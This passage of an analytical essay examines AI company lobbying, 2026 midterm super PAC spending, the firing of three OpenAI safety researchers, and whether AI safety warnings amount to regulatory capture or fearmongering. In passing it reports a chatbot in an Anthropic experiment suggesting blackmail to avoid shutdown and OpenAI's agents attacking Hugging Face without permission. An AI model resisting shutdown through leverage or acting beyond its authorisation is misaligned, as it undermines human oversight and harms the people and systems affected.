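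OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when the news site The Information published a leak about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The company began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times, its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

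The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies leaking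 anything to The Information.

Balesni, one of the three researchers, thinks OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter, the three asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors in, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to protect open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. The blogger thezvi, who sides with the researchers, points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026) that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He also concedes that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its grounds for firing someone.

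Outsiders can't tell which side is right from what either has released. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and these three have reputations to defend. If the three are right, people who press for safety inside an AI company can lose very well-paid jobs. If OpenAI is right, the firings aren't evidence of what employees lose by warning. Either way, other employees may have become more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

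### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Federal lobbying reports from before the midterm campaign show how little the independent groups spent. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though the reports don't show how much of that concerned AI. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent well under $1 million.

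Election spending was much larger and more evenly matched. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic is its largest known backer. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals after the vote:

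| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. The lower total Stan cites for AI super PACs, $79 million, covers only House and Senate seats.

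The pro-regulation network therefore spent more than its rival, even though some advocates describe themselves as outgunned. But much of its money came from an AI company. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given the network's non-profit arm $20 million. Anthropic donated again in July, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) then put its share at half of the reported $80 million. Amodei personally gave Public First another $1 million.

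Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. But a group that can pay for its other advocacy with Anthropic's money has more left over for campaigns. Non-profits of this type also don't have to name their donors, so the public can't check the interests of everyone who supplied the rest of the money. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that doesn't have to name its donors either.

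Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, but WYSU (2026) reported in June that it had raised a little over $75 million. It spent $54 million and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, which adds up to roughly the June figure. Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores.

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress from Manhattan, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. Pro-safety committees spent $19 million supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Fortune (2026), but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He told the two companies behind the money that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

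The same investors also gave a great deal outside these networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly for Republicans. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Not all of this was about AI; Andreessen and Horowitz, for instance, also invest in cryptocurrency and wanted friendly rules for it. But their firm has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, so they have far more money at stake in AI regulation than anyone on a think-tank salary.

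The results don't show which side got more for its money. Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to the House. But Public First and other supporters of regulation still have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president, while Leading the Future can rely on AI regulation needing 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman pointed out after the election.

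## The charge that AI companies warn in order to capture regulation

Critics accuse Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, of warning of catastrophe to obtain rules that will hold back competitors. Anthropic paid for much of the campaign for stricter AI rules in the 2026 midterms. It also builds some of the most capable models in the world, so the charge of wanting control over a technology it can't make does not apply to it.

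### How economists recognise capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give firms money, keep new competitors out of their market, suppress substitutes or fix prices. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise to get these favours, while customers who each lose a few dollars won't organise to stop them. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport.

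The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* presents Stigler's theory as the answer to Trump's question about when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The theory only partly answers that question, because Stigler explained why industries want rules that make them richer. A critic who relies on him has to show that the rules Anthropic wants would help Anthropic.

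Bruce Yandle's 1983 article on bootleggers and Baptists, the source of Andreessen's analogy, added moral campaigners. The bootleggers don't need to deceive the Baptists, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol. But those who profit from a rule care about its details. In 1977, for example, environmentalists and eastern coal producers both supported changes to the Clean Air Act that led new power stations to install sulphur-removing equipment even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. This protected eastern mines from western competition and made clean air more expensive than it needed to be.

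Theories like these make capture easy to suspect. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complain that scholars often diagnose it merely because a firm benefited from a rule. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By Carpenter's standard of proof, a critic has to:

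1. say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter also describes "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. Specialists in AI policy seem to worry more about this than about rules that are too strict. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

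| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, so that officials discuss some problems and not others | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews record what a small group of experts believed, not how much influence the companies actually had.

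*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: the speed of innovation, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and officials' ignorance, which forces them to seek advice from the companies they regulate. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. It also predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals whose income AI threatens would put pressure on an AI regulator.

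### The exchange of October 2025

In the essay that provoked Sacks's accusation of "fear-mongering", Jack Clark described AI as "more akin to something grown than something made" and wrote that companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) said that years of listening to corporate spin had convinced him that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought their company gave everyone else an excuse to build AI.

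Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), where he stressed how much he agreed with Vance about using AI in medicine. He defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's new safety law, by pointing out that it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

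This is a good answer for start-ups that pay to use Claude but less reassuring for those that hope to train a rival, so it matters which start-ups the law covers.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

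Few start-ups could afford to reach even the computing threshold. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, those hours would cost about $140 million.

| Developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Main duties under SB 53 |
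|---|---|---|---|
| Established frontier company | Yes | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents |
| Rich laboratory with little to sell | Yes | No | Publish a short report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents |
| Start-up training a smaller model | No | No | None |
| Start-up selling an app that runs on Claude | No | No | None |

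OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are large frontier developers. So is xAI, because SpaceX has bought it and the law counts affiliates' revenue. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars by 2025 but had sold no product, so it would have only the lighter duties if it trained a large enough model. Training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

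New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties and also counts a model as frontier at 10^26 operations. Legislators elsewhere have borrowed these figures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that used both thresholds and died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. A federal draft from June 2026 also reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

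Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's campaign hurts start-ups is therefore wrong about SB 53. He had a better case against state regulation in general. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, for instance, applied to ordinary businesses that used AI in decisions such as hiring, though it did not address catastrophic risks.

A revenue threshold can still favour the largest companies, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one with $50 billion. Even so, a company that can spend $140 million on one training run could probably afford the $10 million.

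Anthropic's proposal would cover some companies that SB 53's stricter duties miss. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework Anthropic published in June applies to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no AI revenue could therefore qualify through its spending. Regulating such a laboratory would burden a future competitor, but the laboratory could also build a dangerous model, so the proposal is consistent with both a commercial motive and a sincere concern about safety.

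### What OpenAI said and what it lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper sent to them, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, but withdrew the threat within days.

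OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress rather than California should regulate frontier AI. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous".

OpenAI's record looks more like corrosive capture than an attempt to keep competitors out through licensing. The European case comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard, since OpenAI asked for particular changes and some of them appeared in later versions of the act. But Google and Microsoft wanted similar changes, and France and Germany later resisted strict rules partly to protect European AI companies, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed.

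### What Anthropic said and what it lobbied for

Anthropic has supported more laws than OpenAI, but it also asked for a weaker SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the proposed new agency and stopped the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain.

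In 2025 Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. His criticism fits poorly with the accusation that Anthropic wants to crush those companies. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign.

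The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken legislation in both California and New York. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's reply to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 support the Center's charge, but they came two years before Amodei's call for a slowdown, and a company might sincerely change its mind in that time.

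In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo reviews by outside evaluators. The Department of Commerce could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of grave harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. The bill would also override some state laws.

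Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says the government would be unable to regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This overstates the limit, because the duties to test and report would still apply. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage already appeared in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But California used it to describe the dangers that companies must plan for, while Anthropic used it to limit when the government could intervene.

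The draft also seems to conflict with Anthropic's public position. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft contradicts this only if it is too weak to count as a strong law. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first calls it "pretty reasonable", but weaker in important respects than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had already introduced in the House. He suggests an innocent reason for limiting the power to block models, which is that a president who disliked one company might abuse it. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three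 weeks in June.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the part on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants. But he thinks offering this one as a starting point suggests Anthropic would be content with a compromise he finds unacceptable.

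The draft doesn't meet Carpenter's standard of proof, because Congress hasn't passed it and policy hasn't changed. But it is evidence that Anthropic wanted the government to have little power to stop its models. That is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge that the company uses fear to bring about heavy regulation.

### Amodei's plan to slow AI development

Amodei's September 2026 essay made a much more ambitious proposal than the draft bill. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of the time would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn so much from the current models. Outside researchers can judge this technical reason for themselves, even if they suspect he changed his mind because Anthropic, which was behind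 OpenAI in 2023, was leading the race by 2026.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

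Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These agreements might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

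US antitrust law is also an obstacle to the plan for companies to coordinate. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a simple restriction on output, which is illegal whatever the companies' reasons. If the court saw the agreement as part of a legitimate collaboration, it would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules for some safety discussions.

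Amodei published the second part on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. Under his proposal, the government could block unsafe models. thezvi reports that Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and that he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. His position on the states was quite different from the one in the October draft.

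Under the speed limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

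Some safety researchers thought the proposal far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, worried about a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably measure the danger of a future model.

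Bullock had been fairly kind about the October draft, but by then he was much harsher. He said that Anthropic had supported "exactly one federal bill", which contained none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. He proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a good test of whether the company means what it says, and it is easier to apply because Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

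### The cartel objection

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies whatever Amodei intends. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and if they all slowed down, each could spend less without losing ground. The article compares this to a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would keep prices high. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, so an exemption for small companies doesn't prove that a rule is harmless to competition.

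The argument about spending is plausible, but a slowdown could also hurt a company that is ahead by giving its rivals time to catch up. And if a race makes a catastrophe more likely, an agreement to end it is worth having even if it saves the companies money and Amodei's shareholders profit. To show capture by Carpenter's standard, a critic first has to say what the public interest requires. That depends on how dangerous AI is, so the cartel objection can't replace an argument about the danger.

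A slowdown would be worth much less to the leading companies if their customers could switch to models from companies that hadn't slowed down. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports on an earlier dispute in November 2025, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI carried out almost by itself. A senator called for tougher regulation, and Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

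The thresholds in existing laws exclude many open-weight models, but stricter laws might not. If a law required developers to ensure that nobody could remove a model's safeguards, a company like Anthropic could try to comply by controlling access to its models. Developers of open-weight models cannot control access, so the law would effectively ban the most powerful open models. That ban would help Anthropic commercially, and it might also prevent the misuse that Anthropic warns about.

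Open models have uses in security. Claude's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's analysis of an attack by OpenAI's agents, so the company used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. A regulator that considered only the dangers of open models would overlook such uses.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, which would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He says this position has caused trouble with business partners, and that the company gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Both count in his favour, but Anthropic could still benefit from the controls.

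In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Amodei sincere but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. His objection that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is not quite fair, because even the first essay asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. His doubts about the evaluators are more convincing. He argues that supervisors inside banks have power because the government backs them, whereas an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to expose the fraud at Enron. A law that gave a public body the power to choose and pay the evaluators would answer much of this objection.

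### The timing of the stock market listing

Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day the second essay appeared.

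Investors who expected the proposed laws to hurt Anthropic badly probably wouldn't have bought more of its shares. But a single day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news. The size of the offering doesn't show that raising alarm helped the company either. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below the roughly $2 trillion the press had expected in September.

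Anthropic needed a lot of money to keep up with its rivals, so it had an obvious reason to go public in 2026 whether or not Amodei believed his warnings. Going public did give him a new conflict of interest, because he now asks for a slowdown on behalf of a company whose shareholders expect it to grow.

### What company heads said before they had companies

Scott Alexander answers the charge of regulatory capture on Astral Codex Ten by showing that the heads of AI companies voiced these fears before they had AI companies to protect. In 2014, when Elon Musk had no AI business, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international oversight. Amodei debated Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

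In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. So Amodei was interested in coordination nearly a decade before Anthropic could have profited from a cartel.

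Altman's case is less clear. When he called for governments to regulate superhuman AI in February 2015, he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI, which he presumably counted among the good guys. In June 2015 he said, in what some people think was a joke, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies".

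Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that these men invented their fears to help their companies, but it doesn't show that their companies' lobbying is free of self-interest. Amodei could have feared a race since 2013 and still approved a draft bill in 2026 that protected Anthropic from the government, which would make him both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms. Vance's remark that Amodei is earnest doesn't rule out self-interest either, although it is awkward for the administration because Sacks was accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture that same week.

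### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They say Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that a few people could use them to gain too much power. They accuse the company of weakening its own safety pledges, say it has "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and begin their conclusion with "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

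One of these charges concerns Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Max Tegmark added that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" on self-improvement in private, and boast about it to investors. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a less private example, a stock market filing in which Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, and called this a "virtuous cycle".

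The signatories include both supporters and opponents of faster AI development, as well as the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

Andreessen argued that sincere campaigners give cover to companies that want to capture regulation. That was a reasonable worry about SB 53, which Encode and Anthropic both supported. By November 2026, however, some of the best-known campaigners were themselves accusing AI companies of capture, just as Anthropic was asking the public to buy its shares.

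The Dossier acknowledges the split but argues that both sides want to move power from individuals to a central authority. Both do want governments to restrict AI. But the bans on superintelligence that ControlAI and MIRI want would stop Anthropic from building the systems it is racing towards, whereas Amodei's plan would let it build them more slowly. A critic may reasonably oppose both, but evidence that Anthropic would profit from Amodei's plan does not count against the people who want to stop Anthropic.

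## Whether fear is used as a tool

The accusation's fourth premise is that AI safety advocates spread more fear than the evidence warrants. Someone can do that honestly by misjudging the evidence. Fearmongering means spreading more fear than the speaker believes the evidence supports.

A doctor who warns a heavy smoker about lung cancer may frighten him, but she believes what she says. If the patient is seventeen and isn't worried about cancer, she may talk about yellow teeth instead, because that is the true message most likely to work. She would be fearmongering if she told him that one more cigarette would probably kill him. To show that AI safety advocates are fearmongering, a critic therefore needs evidence that they don't believe what they say, and neither a frightening tone nor a communications plan is enough to show that.

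### How campaigners choose their messages

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, makes a careful version of the complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a British group's study, which found that messages about extinction had largely failed, while those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. When he hears an argument against AI, he asks whether the people making it are consistent or just promoting whatever might sway the public that month.

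Campaigners do test messages. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who is hostile to the safety movement, has reported on surveys by the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. According to a Ben's Bites summary of her report, the groups found that the phrase "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better on Democrats.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now campaign on AI safety. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message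 high marks. Jobs ranked first among the six themes and extinction ranked last.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They hope politicians will respond with safety tests, outside audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Campaigners can follow most of this advice honestly, since someone who fears extinction can also believe that chatbots harm some children. But a voter who supports a law to protect children may not realise that its promoters chose the subject with a different danger in mind. The researchers published their strategy, but the voter is unlikely to have read it.

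Worse, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to use the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They explain that the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend telling vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows that advice expects the audience to overestimate the danger. This is very close to fearmongering, although the danger isn't extinction.

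Safety groups also pay other people to spread the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for video creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI sponsored videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then got 10 million views.

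Spartz took the word from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a viewer who saw only the title would have had a poor idea of the experiment's main finding. He also said that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". This shows a campaigner choosing a word because it was more alarming, which is what Ng complains about, though it doesn't show that Spartz privately thinks AI is safe.

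Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, gave the same audience different advice. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." That may alarm them, but he is telling them what he thinks. By Ng's standard, he is more honest than a campaigner who shares his fear but talks about jobs because jobs poll better.

### Danger as advertising

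Critics of AI companies argue that calling a product deadly can help sell it. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth a huge share of society's resources. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the milder claim that warnings of extinction can double as a sales pitch, which could be true even if everyone who gives the warnings is sincere.

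Some critics call the practice "criti-hype". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines this as using exaggerated self-criticism to promote the power of a technology. He wrote for Pull the Plug, a British campaign that opposes AI but rejects the warnings of extinction. He lists loss of control among the industry's scares and says that none of them has come true. This claim is strange, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without permission three months before he made it in October 2026.

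The usual precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in The Straits Times, says that nothing happened except greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building. OpenAI was probably too cautious, but it had warned about spam rather than the end of the world, and a company that was sincerely unsure of the risks might well release a model in stages.

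An internal email from June 2019, which later came out in a court case, suggests that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July because its chief technology officer was worried about how far Google had pulled ahead in AI. A critic might otherwise suspect that the scare over GPT-2 helped to bring in the money, since OpenAI was still withholding the full model at the time.

Claude Mythos is a better test because Anthropic's warning was specific enough to check. In April 2026 the company announced that the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Google and Apple, Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur. Critics called the decision a marketing ploy, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The hosts of All-In, the podcast on which Sacks appears, discussed whether the decision was risk management or strategic positioning,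 according to Shortform's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026).

Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too. Altman may have come to share the worry, or decided that the marketing worked.

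Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company for withholding the model and helping other firms repair their software. A software maker who receives a report of a flaw can check whether it is real, so Anthropic could not have invented the flaws without being caught. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told KQED that the alarm arose because finding flaws is the first step in attacking a system.

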